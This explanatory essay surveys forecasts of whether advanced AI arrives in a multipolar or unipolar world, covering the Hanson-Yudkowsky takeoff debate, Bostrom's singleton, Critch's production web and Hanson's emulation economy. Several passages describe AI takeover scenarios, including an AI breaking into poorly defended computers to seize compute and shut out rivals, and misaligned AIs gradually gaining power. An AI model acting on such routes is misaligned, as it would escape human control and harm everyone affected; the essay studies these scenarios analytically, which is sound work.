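# Forecasts that advanced AI arrives in a world of many comparable powers

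## What it means to forecast many powers rather than one

In writing about AI's future, a multipolar outcome is a world in which several actors hold comparable power and none can impose its will on all the others. The actors might be governments, companies, AI systems with goals of their own, or a mixture. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, human or AI, can dominate the rest. Writers have disagreed about which outcome advanced AI would bring since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on a blog.

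Whether advanced AI arrives under one power or many affects what anyone should prepare for. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that most methods for making AI safe are designed for a single powerful system. These methods suit a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, comes from one institution that could test it, correct it and add safeguards. If general ability instead appears across many systems with different owners, no institution is in a position to do this for the whole group.

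### One power, several powers, and the lead between them

Hanson describes the unipolar route, which he calls a local explosion, though he thinks it implausible. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes, a small team and one AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in AI software architecture and applies it to the system. Together they quickly find several related innovations, and the AI soon becomes better at stealing or inventing than everyone else on Earth combined.

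In 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a multipolar scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, competing technology companies sell software that automates management, and firms in nearly every industry adopt it because those that hold back fall behind. Over time, the mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities come to trade largely with one another in what Critch calls a production web, with no company giving orders to all the rest.

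Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its speed need not determine polarity, though people often argue about the two together because a very fast takeoff could plausibly leave rivals no time to respond. Critch combines slow and fast takeoffs with unipolar and multipolar ones and tells multipolar stories at both speeds. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model in which the length of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome. Two AIs each pass through a takeoff of the same length, and the leader wins if it can attack before the follower has completed a defence. The outcome therefore depends only on how far the follower lags behind and how long attack and defence take. This result assumes that the two takeoffs are equally long. It also relies on an unusual definition of takeoff,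 which in their model ends once an AI acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, possibly well before it is superintelligent.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as large enough depends on the holder's circumstances. A technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler, unlike a destroyer, may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

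A decisive advantage is hard to recognise even afterwards, because whether a country had one depends on what would have happened if it had tried to use it. Participants in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, discussed the American atomic monopoly after 1945. One suggested that the United States could have used its first few bombs on Soviet cities, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace found the first scenario plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have done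 the same. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), takes the case as evidence that a lead in one weapon can fall short of dominance. The example settles little, since the United States never made the attempt.

The term "singleton" comes from Bostrom (2005), who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

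Bostrom allows that a singleton could form without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, or if a moral code spread that rewarded those who kept it and made compliance easy to monitor. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does. An observer who saw millions of parties quarrelling might therefore wrongly conclude that nobody was in charge.

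### Many of what?

"Many AIs" can mean many AI systems, many powers that act independently, or many principals. A principal is the person or group whose instructions or interests an AI system serves.

Suppose one company trains a model, runs a million copies of it, and rents them to 50,000 customers. If the company can switch off, retrain or redirect any copy when it likes, and the customers cannot, then the million AI systems amount to one independent power. They serve 50,000 principals, or 50,001 if the company keeps some copies for its own work. If the company then cancels the rentals and puts every copy on its own projects, there are still a million systems but only one principal. If the copies instead stop obeying anybody, but still share the goals they acquired in training and act together, they are still one power and serve no human principal.

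A multipolar outcome is defined by the presence of several independent powers, and some writers make this explicit. Wu holds that multi-AI competition requires several AI systems with different goals, each holding only part of the power over the world and none able to destroy or control the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count only AIs that plan strategically and seek power, and ask how likely it is that just one of them ends up in charge, given that at least one exists. Critch uses "multipolar" for scenarios with multiple AI-enabled superpowers, a phrase that could cover machines, companies or states.

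Other writers have AI systems in mind as the powers. Tomašev and colleagues describe networks of agents that pass tasks to one another. The agents may be copies of a single base model, which the paper treats as an advantage because it would reduce conflicts of aims within the group. That would help the group work well, but it is also a reason to doubt that the agents would check one another, so a network of thousands of agents may amount to only one power or a few. A large number of AI products on the market is therefore weak evidence for a multipolar world unless we also know who can stop whom.

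### The main positions

Five works, by four sets of authors, make most of the argument for "many". The first is a 2008 debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected in a book. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson argued that AI would change the world gradually through the work of many inventors, much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. In Eric Drexler's 2019 model of comprehensive AI services, superintelligent abilities are more likely to arise from the coordination of many services, each confined to a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. In Critch's 2021 stories, competition among many automated companies ends in human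 extinction with no single culprit. The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues (2025) is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself.

These positions differ in strength as well as in content. Hanson and Drexler say which course of events they think is more likely. Tomašev and colleagues call their scenario highly plausible and ask people to take it seriously, which is weaker than saying it will probably happen. Critch tells stories to illustrate a mechanism and gives no odds for them. Citing all four as making the same forecast would overstate how much they agree.

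### Arrival, persistence and preference

Someone who predicts a multipolar future may mean that advanced AI will arrive in a multipolar world, or that the world will stay multipolar afterwards. Quite often they also mean that this would be good. None of these claims implies another, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

Claims about arrival usually include the words "by default", which here means "if nobody deliberately unifies or divides power". The default excludes both a treaty that merges all AI projects and a law that breaks up the largest one. It has to include companies and states trying to get ahead of one another and to win if they can. If it excluded all such attempts, "multipolar by default" would be true by definition and would not be a forecast. A claim about the default can be correct even if events turn out otherwise, because it describes a baseline and governments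 may well intervene to unify or divide power.

The patchwork hypothesis, for example, is a claim only about arrival, specifically where general intelligence first appears. One power could still emerge after a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues leave room for single systems that reach general ability later, and they suggest watching networks of agents for signs of consolidation, such as stable clusters with heavy traffic among their members.

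Forecasting that many powers will persist is a stronger claim than forecasting that they will exist when advanced AI arrives. Wu claims only that competition among AIs would be stable for a significant time, and expressly not for eternity. Any stronger claim contrasts with what Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He regards the question as open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. Because the hypothesis gives no date, it is compatible with everything that Hanson, Drexler, and Tomašev and colleagues expect of AI's arrival, and a multipolar decade or century would not refute it.

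Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a singleton. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and multinational organisations, and the trend points towards a single order. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI itself could make such an order easier to set up, although cryptography might hinder forms that rely on strong central control. One agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then keep others from catching up. People might also want a singleton to solve problems that separate powers cannot, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars.

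The historical trend is the weaker part of this case. Political units have become larger, but there have always been several leading powers. A state that absorbs its neighbours still faces other states, whereas a singleton would face none, so the final merger would lack whatever influence outside rivals had on earlier ones.

The case for the hypothesis rests more on Bostrom's remark that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. If so, a multipolar world could give way to a singleton in any century and never return. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each century brings a 2% chance that a permanent singleton forms. The chance that none has formed after a hundred centuries is then 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. But if the 2% halves every century because the surviving powers get better at defending themselves, the chance that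 no singleton ever forms is about 96%. Believers and doubters in the hypothesis can thus agree about the coming century but disagree completely about "eventually", because they disagree about whether the danger of unification fades. Distance matters too, since Bostrom grants that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Whether any of this would be welcome is a separate dispute. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. A bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, because there would be no rival societies to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, as there are today when a state fails. The earlier *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes one way unchecked competition might end. Uploaded minds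 hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, because those that do so outcompete the rest, until nothing conscious remains to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom argues that if competition does lead that way, only a singleton could prevent it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively lean the other way. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence through coalitions, as small states do. They concede that long wars among AIs could cause human casualties and reverse this conclusion. Another weak point is that the proportion will settle near a tenth only if the AIs' values vary independently. A thousand copies of one model count as a single draw,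 so they will probably all be friendly or all be unfriendly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference and their forecast do not depend on each other. They tell readers who think a unipolar world is safer to reverse every safety recommendation in the draft, but this does not change the model that estimates which outcome is more likely.

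## Why innovation might stay spread across the economy

Robin Hanson forecasts many powers mainly because of his view of how innovation happens. In a restatement of his position that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and criticises, he expects a transition at some point in the next few centuries. Over roughly a decade, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years, as it does now, to doubling every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, but he expects the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project leaving the rest behind.

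### The steps of a local explosion

The passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes describes the opposite case, the local explosion, as a series of events that must all happen for the explosion to occur.

1. A small team with one AI system finds a big innovation in AI architecture, the high-level design of the system.
2. The team and its AI quickly find several related ones.
3. They keep the whole set secret for long enough that nobody else can use it.
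4. The AI outdoes the rest of the world combined at theft, at making itself smarter, or at some mix of the two.
5. Its resources outgrow those of the world economy and it takes over, all within days to months.

The fourth step is the most demanding, because the AI has to beat a world that is also innovating and guarding its property with the help of other AIs. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks how the small project in Nick Bostrom's version could plausibly innovate better than everyone else combined, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can.

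Hanson also lists the arguments believers give. Humans can do many kinds of mental tasks, they outperform other primates, and people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Believers take these facts as signs of a powerful general ingredient in intelligence, and human biases as signs that a better design is possible. They often add that the world spends far too little on research, that a few geniuses produce most progress, and that the modestly higher wages of clever people understate how much cleverness could help with theft or AI design.

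### Hanson's fifteen reasons

The largest group of Hanson's fifteen reasons concerns how minds are built. He holds that high-level architecture made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research, and that new proposals for architectures have become rare. He thinks brains are like cities and ecosystems, where many capable details matter more than the overall plan. If many distinct modules contribute to every task, that would explain why abilities are correlated even if there is no single ingredient for a team to discover. He also argues that humans are less general than they look, since they are bad at most mental tasks their ancestors had no use for. He regards many human biases as useful adaptations to social life, and expects very smart AIs to have many biases too.

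Innovation might also stay spread out because progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. Faster computers let researchers try more ideas and make some old ideas practical. A team then can't get far ahead by cleverness alone, because rivals with similar computers will tend to find similar algorithms.

Three of the reasons are about human origins. Human brains seem to differ only modestly from those of other primates, and at first the difference let humans innovate faster without making them directly better at tasks. Hanson thinks humans won mainly by sharing culture. There is plausibly a threshold where a species starts to pass on more knowledge than it loses. Knowledge then builds up over generations, so a small difference in brains can lead to an enormous difference in power.

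The remaining four come from economics. Research may be underfunded, but not vastly. Most economic progress does not come from basic research, most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work.

The list is weaker than its length suggests, because several reasons restate one another and most are claims of degree ("modestly", "vastly") whose force depends largely on how much is enough. When a reader complained that the underlying citations gave less support than Hanson's confident wording implied, Muehlhauser agreed. The reasons are also about small teams. If progress in algorithms depends on hardware, a basement project has little hope, but a company that can buy more hardware than anyone else has a better chance.

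### Lumpy and smooth progress

Hanson calls progress lumpy when a few large advances account for much of the total gain. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, written about a decade after his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he says unusual lumpiness is the main reason he can see to expect one AI project to pull far ahead.

A toy case shows why lumpiness matters. Suppose two equally good teams race to find 1,000 equal advances, each advance is equally likely to go to either team, and neither team can copy the other. Chance will typically split the advances about 513 to 487, a negligible lead. If the same total progress comes in four large advances, there is a five-in-eight chance that one team will get at least three of them, even though the teams are still equally good.

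Hanson argues that real progress is mostly smooth, citing research on innovation in general that finds most of the value in many small improvements. He grants exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. He also concluded there that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning, and estimated that it was at least a century away. His claim that progress is mostly smooth could hold even if human-level AI arrives sooner.

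Yudkowsky offered a counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without human knowledge of it and quickly surpassed programs that had used such knowledge. Hanson replied that one large advance should not much change estimates of how advances are distributed, just as one large earthquake should not much change estimates for earthquakes. He said stronger evidence would be two big jumps in a row, or data showing that a few machine learning papers collect an unusually large share of citations. He expected no such pattern in the citations, because most fields have nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year.

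This test is weaker than it looks. The study Hanson relies on attributes the common curve partly to researchers' habit of citing papers that others have already cited. That habit could produce the same curve whether a field's advances are tiny or huge. Hanson considered a version of this objection in a later addition to the post, called it unlikely, and suggested that patent values might be a more direct measure.

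A history of small steps in research also cannot rule out lumpy results, meaning a sudden jump in what the finished product does. A reader of the same post pointed out that the first atomic bomb required many small improvements, which individually added nothing to the explosive yield but together raised it from zero to about 22 kilotons. Figures on ordinary innovation don't settle whether AI has a threshold of this kind, because that depends on the nature of intelligence.

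### Can rivals copy the leader?

Even a large advance gives only a brief lead if others can copy it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) lists conditions that affect how unequal competitors' results are. Results are more unequal when a few design choices are crucial, and less unequal when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they depend on one another's products. In Hanson's reading of history, the first form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, while farming and industry left far more room for latecomers, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

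Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He said he focused mostly on recursivity and on how early wins help produce later ones.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team built hypertext and the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help people build better ones, and he led a skilled group that pursued this for years. They gave a famous demonstration in 1968, lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users, and he doubts that the group was held back by only a few missing insights.

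Engelbart's laboratory is evidence against the view that a self-improving tool kit is enough to take over the world. It is weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself, because people still did the thinking in the laboratory and better tools sped up only part of their work. Yudkowsky used recursivity and cumulative advantage to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

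### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, that their lines split only a few million years ago, and that the gross anatomy of their brains has not diverged very much, yet only humans build cities. If such a small change in design produced such a large change in power, intelligence may have a critical threshold, and an AI project that crossed it could leap ahead of projects just short of it. He says the evidence only "lightly suggests" this. A few million years is long enough for many adaptations, so the human advantage may have come from a cascade of improvements, each making the next possible.

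Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* presents a dialogue in which a sceptic who has seen only natural selection doubts that the new hominid brains will amount to much. The believer expects hominids to build on one another's ideas but leave chimpanzees out, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's ideas are worth. The sceptic asks why, since chimpanzees have 95% of the same genes and ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous, so that chimpanzees can't keep up, but has only guesses about the cause.

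Hanson responded in the comments that useful genes could not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, so the innovation could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, ideas travel by imitation and talk, which has limited the advantage of whoever has them first. He asked what would stop an innovation found by one AI from reaching the others. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive innovations would be changes to the AI's own thinking machinery, and that even if AIs did trade such improvements, a person could not install a better cortical algorithm in a human head. This is a strong reason to think humans could fall behind AIs as a group, but a much weaker reason to think one AI would leave the other AIs behind, because software can be copied from one machine to another.

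Yudkowsky's other main argument is about AI improving AI. In *Hard Takeoff* he compares a bond that pays a fixed sum each year with a bond whose owner reinvests the payments. The fixed payments add up along a straight line, *y = mt*. With reinvestment, the total grows in proportion to its size, *dy/dt = my*, so growth is exponential. Human researchers with roughly constant brains already produce something like exponential progress. When the research improves the researcher, he expects the process either to fizzle out or to explode. A smooth, gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thinks is unlikely.

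His equation doesn't show this by itself. As a reader objected, *dy/dt = my* gives smooth exponential growth for any positive *m*, whether fast or slow. A more general equation, *dy/dt = my^p*, expresses the idea better, where *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If *p* is one half, ability eventually grows only as the square of time. If *p* is 2, it reaches infinity on a finite date. No physical system can do that, but it represents an explosion. Steady exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1. But when *p* is close to 1, the curve looks exponential for a long time, and *m* still determines whether doubling takes an hour or a decade. Yudkowsky declined to predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively because he expected bottlenecks and sudden insights to make it irregular.

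Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* retells Enrico Fermi's 1942 experiment, in which physicists stacked layers of uranium and graphite under a stadium in Chicago. Whether the reaction in such a pile grows or dies away depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a *k* of 0.9994 the reaction dies away, but Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI can't repeat one improvement the way uranium repeats one reaction, but he thinks one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

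The most direct objection is that returns diminish. According to *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 post, a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice, and programmers usually find the largest gains first. Yudkowsky had already argued that limits far above the human brain would not prevent an explosion. Nobody knows how close AI is to such limits, so neither argument gives its side much support.

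The chain reaction, however, could span a whole industry. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement across the industry, but to fewer than one inside any single company, the industry can have explosive growth that no company could sustain alone. Self-improvement is thus a reason to expect fast progress, and Yudkowsky needed a further reason to expect the explosion to be local. *Hard Takeoff* offers two possible reasons.

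One is a sudden gain in computing power. He imagines an AI whose planned improvements would take fifty years at its present pace. It breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents them, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. If that makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years, even before the earlier ones begin to speed up the later ones. An AI that seizes the spare computers first may also be able to keep later AIs from using them.

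The other candidate addresses Hanson's question about the rest of the world combined. Four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. A thousand scientists who have read all the papers in their field between them, but must share ideas slowly in words, are not equal to one mind that has read everything and can connect it directly. If the same holds above the human level, the combined research of everyone else may count for less than their numbers suggest. This is Yudkowsky's best reply to Hanson, but it applies only once one AI is well above the rest. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson objected to this argument because an AI's superintelligence cannot explain how it got through the early growth that made it superintelligent.

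### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts much of what Yudkowsky says about the end of the process but disagrees about what comes before it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 post, quotes him as saying that the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI. The weaker kind might make the world economy grow by 50% a year and the stronger kind by 100%, and he thinks years probably separate the two.

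The argument is that people who stand to earn a fortune from a finished technology will sell a slightly worse version first. If a technology can do something well after a year of work, it can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years, because most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work tolerably without some of them. The 2020 post gives two kinds of exception. Powered flight came suddenly partly because very few people were working on it, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't work at all until everything is in place. Many people now work on AI, so a sudden jump would require a threshold like the one for nuclear weapons, below which the technology doesn't work at all.

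Christiano's view matters for the number of powers because it implies that when the strongest system appears, companies and governments will already be using systems nearly as good. In a local explosion, they would have almost nothing comparable. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom the post also quotes, reports that Christiano expects many somewhat misaligned AIs to gradually gain power, rather than one AI system to explode and take over.

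Even when progress is smooth, one project can still get far ahead of its rivals, because a fixed lead in time produces a larger gap when growth is faster. When the economy grows by 3% a year, a six-month lead puts a project about 1.5% ahead. If ability doubles every year, the same lead puts it about 41% ahead, and if ability doubles every month, the project is ahead by a factor of 64. Whether so large a gap lets one project dominate depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do with it, so Christiano's argument makes a single winner less likely but does not rule one out.

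### Automation across the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, depart even further from the view that one laboratory will drive innovation. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, Besiroglu compares the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower rose steeply, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of them. He expects very smart AI to be, likewise, one of many changes that growth depends on.

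Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much progress remains by counting "unlocks", their term for large new abilities such as complex game-playing, fluent language and abstract reasoning. Besiroglu thinks one arrived about every three years, while the computing power used for training grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude overall. He sees room for perhaps three or four more before the hardware would take up a sizeable share of world output. On this basis, Erdil expects AI that can do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expects it somewhat earlier. Both expect explosive growth afterwards. They reject the much longer timescale, perhaps centuries, that Erdil gets by extrapolating the share of the economy automated so far, a method he associates with Hanson.

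None of this determines how many powers there would be, since many industries could change at once while all renting their AI from one company. Besiroglu's argument is about how many kinds of innovation a transformation needs, and estimating the number of owners requires a separate argument.

Matthew Barnett, who founded Mechanize with them, addresses the question more directly. He expects successive waves of AI systems to take over more of the world's work and decisions, with no single system playing the critical part. He compares this to a society in which genetically enhanced people gradually rise to most positions of influence without anyone ever building "the superhuman" who seizes power. Barnett is rejecting a sudden takeover by one system, but one company or state could still own most of the systems. Humans may not stay in charge either, since in his account control passes gradually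 to the AIs.

### The record since 2020

The development of large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, has since tested parts of both positions. It has provided evidence against the idea that a small team with a secret could take the lead. The most capable systems have come from organisations with very large computing budgets, and most of them share a design, the transformer, that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers have added many improvements, some of them secret, but mostly through a series of refinements. This is close to what one would expect from Hanson's arguments about architecture and hardware.

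Yudkowsky's windfall also looks harder to get now. In 2008 he could say that computing power far exceeded anyone's knowledge of how to make computers think, but leading developers now fill purpose-built data centres with AI work. A further 10,000-fold increase in computing power for one of them would use up all the room for growth that Besiroglu saw in 2025.

The same record does not show innovation spread widely across the economy. Most large firms, like small teams, cannot carry out training runs on this scale. Hanson's argument makes a more convincing case against a small basement project succeeding than for a world of many comparable developers.

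Hanson's forecast fares worse on generality. He expected broad ability to need many modules and a great mass of detail, but one trained model can write software, translate, summarise contracts and discuss medicine. No community of inventors had to supply the detail module by module, though a defender can say that the model learned it from text that millions of people wrote, which fits Hanson's emphasis on shared culture. In 2008 Hanson titled a post "I Heart Cyc", after a project that entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. General learning from data has since gone much further than hand-entered knowledge did.

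Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, from 2019, quotes one critic, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who took the lesson of deep learning to be that one system trained on a whole task beats a structure that people have assembled from parts. Hanson answered that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones will need more. That may be right about the inside of a model, but a customer still gets all of the model's abilities from one supplier. When the supplier improves the model, its abilities in many industries can improve at once, which makes progress lumpier for users than it was in the underlying research.

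The argument from AI improving AI has been tested less. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, but people still direct much of it, so the years since 2020 provide little evidence about what happens when people no longer need to.

### A new kind of AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that evidence from language models could mislead everyone about whether innovation will stay spread out. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and expects a different kind of AI that learns more as the human brain does. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, and guesses that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models can't, it will take between zero and thirty more person-years of research to build a system that outthinks humans in essentially every field.

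Byrnes expects little warning before AI becomes superhuman because he thinks it will come from systems that don't learn by imitating people. Language models learn to produce what people have written, so they become useful early and pass through the human range gradually. A system that had to work things out for itself would be more like AlphaZero, which learned each game from only the rules. Most of the effort would go into making such a system competent, and making it superhuman would take little more. Researchers who got stuck could also draw on a vast literature on the brain, and plenty of computers are already built. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely arrive with so little warning, but he names a few that people could have invented much earlier, such as wheeled suitcases.

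Christiano's reasoning also applies to the new method, whose first version would probably be inefficient. If it needed a thousand times as much computing power as the finished version, only the largest developers could run it, and they would have time to notice what it could do. They might also combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. Even AlphaZero improves gradually as computing power increases, since going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's might take 30 to 300 times as much. Byrnes disputes the suggestion about combining methods, saying that imitation would hold a brain-like learner back. No experiment can settle the disagreement until somebody builds such a learner.

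If thirty people could do Byrnes's thirty person-years of work in a year, so could thirty people at a rival company once they had the idea. The simpler the core of intelligence is, the easier it is to steal or rediscover. The kind of jump Byrnes describes would stay local only if the discoverer kept the secret long enough to turn the new system into an unassailable lead, which is the third step in Hanson's chain.

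## Economies of copied human minds

Robin Hanson uses arguments about innovation to explain why no single project should outrun the rest, but those arguments leave the resulting world mostly undescribed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes one version of it by assuming that brain emulations, or ems, are cheap and applying standard economics to a society full of them. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Competitive markets have many sellers by definition, so he assumes part of the multipolar picture from the start. The rest depends on what ems are like, especially whether copies of one mind would compete with other minds on ordinary terms or band together and defeat them.

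### What an emulation needs

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) lists three requirements for emulating a human brain on computers. The first is a brain scan fine enough to show the cells, their connections and their chemistry. The second is a model of each type of cell that describes how it turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state. The third is many fast computers working in parallel. Engineers would fit the models to the scan and connect them as the original cells were connected. The result should respond as the original brain would, so an employer could talk to it and offer it a job.

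Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how the whole brain thinks. Hanson therefore assumes that the owner of an early emulation, or "em", can copy it, pause it, or run it faster or slower, but can't extract its musical ability or merge two copies that have led different lives.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would probably make one up. An emulation reproduces the processes that produced the diary, so it would find the memory or report that it had none.

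### From cheap copies to a wage floor

Once a firm has trained one em for a job, it can make a million copies that already have the skill. Today factories can produce machines much faster than families can raise workers, and Hanson notes that a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. If factories can also make workers, the slow growth of the workforce no longer limits production. The supply of labour then grows until another copy would earn less than it costs to run.

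An example with invented numbers shows how this sets wages. Suppose 100,000 human accountants earn $200 a day each, and the hardware, energy and cooling for an equally good accountant em cost $20 a day. Suppose also that the daily wage halves whenever the number of accountants quadruples. The first em earns $180 a day more than it costs, so its owner makes more copies. With 400,000 accountants the wage is $100, and copying is still profitable. It stops being profitable at ten million accountants, when the wage reaches $20. If the daily cost of an em later falls to $10, the wage will also fall to $10 and the number of accountants will rise to 40 million.

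At the $20 floor, each accountant earns 90% less than before, but accountants as a group earn ten times as much, $200 million a day instead of $20 million. Hanson can therefore expect wages to take a larger share of world income while most workers earn little more than their upkeep. Humans cannot live on such wages, so he expects them to support themselves with land, shares and other property, much as retirees do now.

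In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He expects this to happen by the time firms have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds.

Wages would fall to near the cost of hardware only if the owners of the copies competed. A single owner of every accountant em in the example would profit most by stopping at 2.5 million copies and charging $40 a day for each. Such low wages would therefore result from a multipolar economy, and Hanson's prediction of them is not evidence that the economy would be multipolar.

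Competition also affects who gets copied. Suppose one em does 10% more work than the others on the same hardware. If their work is worth $20 a day, its work is worth $22, so its copies can bid the rent for scarce hardware up to $22, and every other em then runs at a loss. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists. In the 2012 talk he suggested that perhaps 300 people would supply most of the em population.

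### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson divides history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the last. In the 2012 talk, he says that the farming economy doubled about every 1,000 years and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. In a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson assumes that the next era will speed up growth by a similar factor, which gives a doubling time of between a week and a month. He uses a month for the rest of the book.

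The talk's rounded figures do not produce that range. Cutting the doubling time from 1,000 years to 15 is a speed-up of about 67 times, and a second speed-up of the same size would cut it to nearly twelve weeks. Reaching one month would take a speed-up of 180 times. The shorter estimates must come from a larger jump, such as the one from foraging to farming, or from other figures for past growth. Either way, the estimates rest on only two earlier transitions, which is very little data.

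Hanson's other estimate comes from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. An economy in which factories make both the machines and the workers might grow at a similar pace.

Hanson suggests that this multipolar em economy would last only a year or two in calendar time before something else replaces it. A typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience that period as one or two thousand years.

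### Many clans, firms and cities

Hanson expects larger organisations than today's. In the 2012 talk he describes a firm of 341 people in which each manager has four direct reports. A single em running 21 times as fast could replace the top 21 managers, which would remove the need for meetings among them. In his book he adds that strong central rulers become more feasible, because a ruler can think faster than everybody else and put copies of itself in positions of trust.

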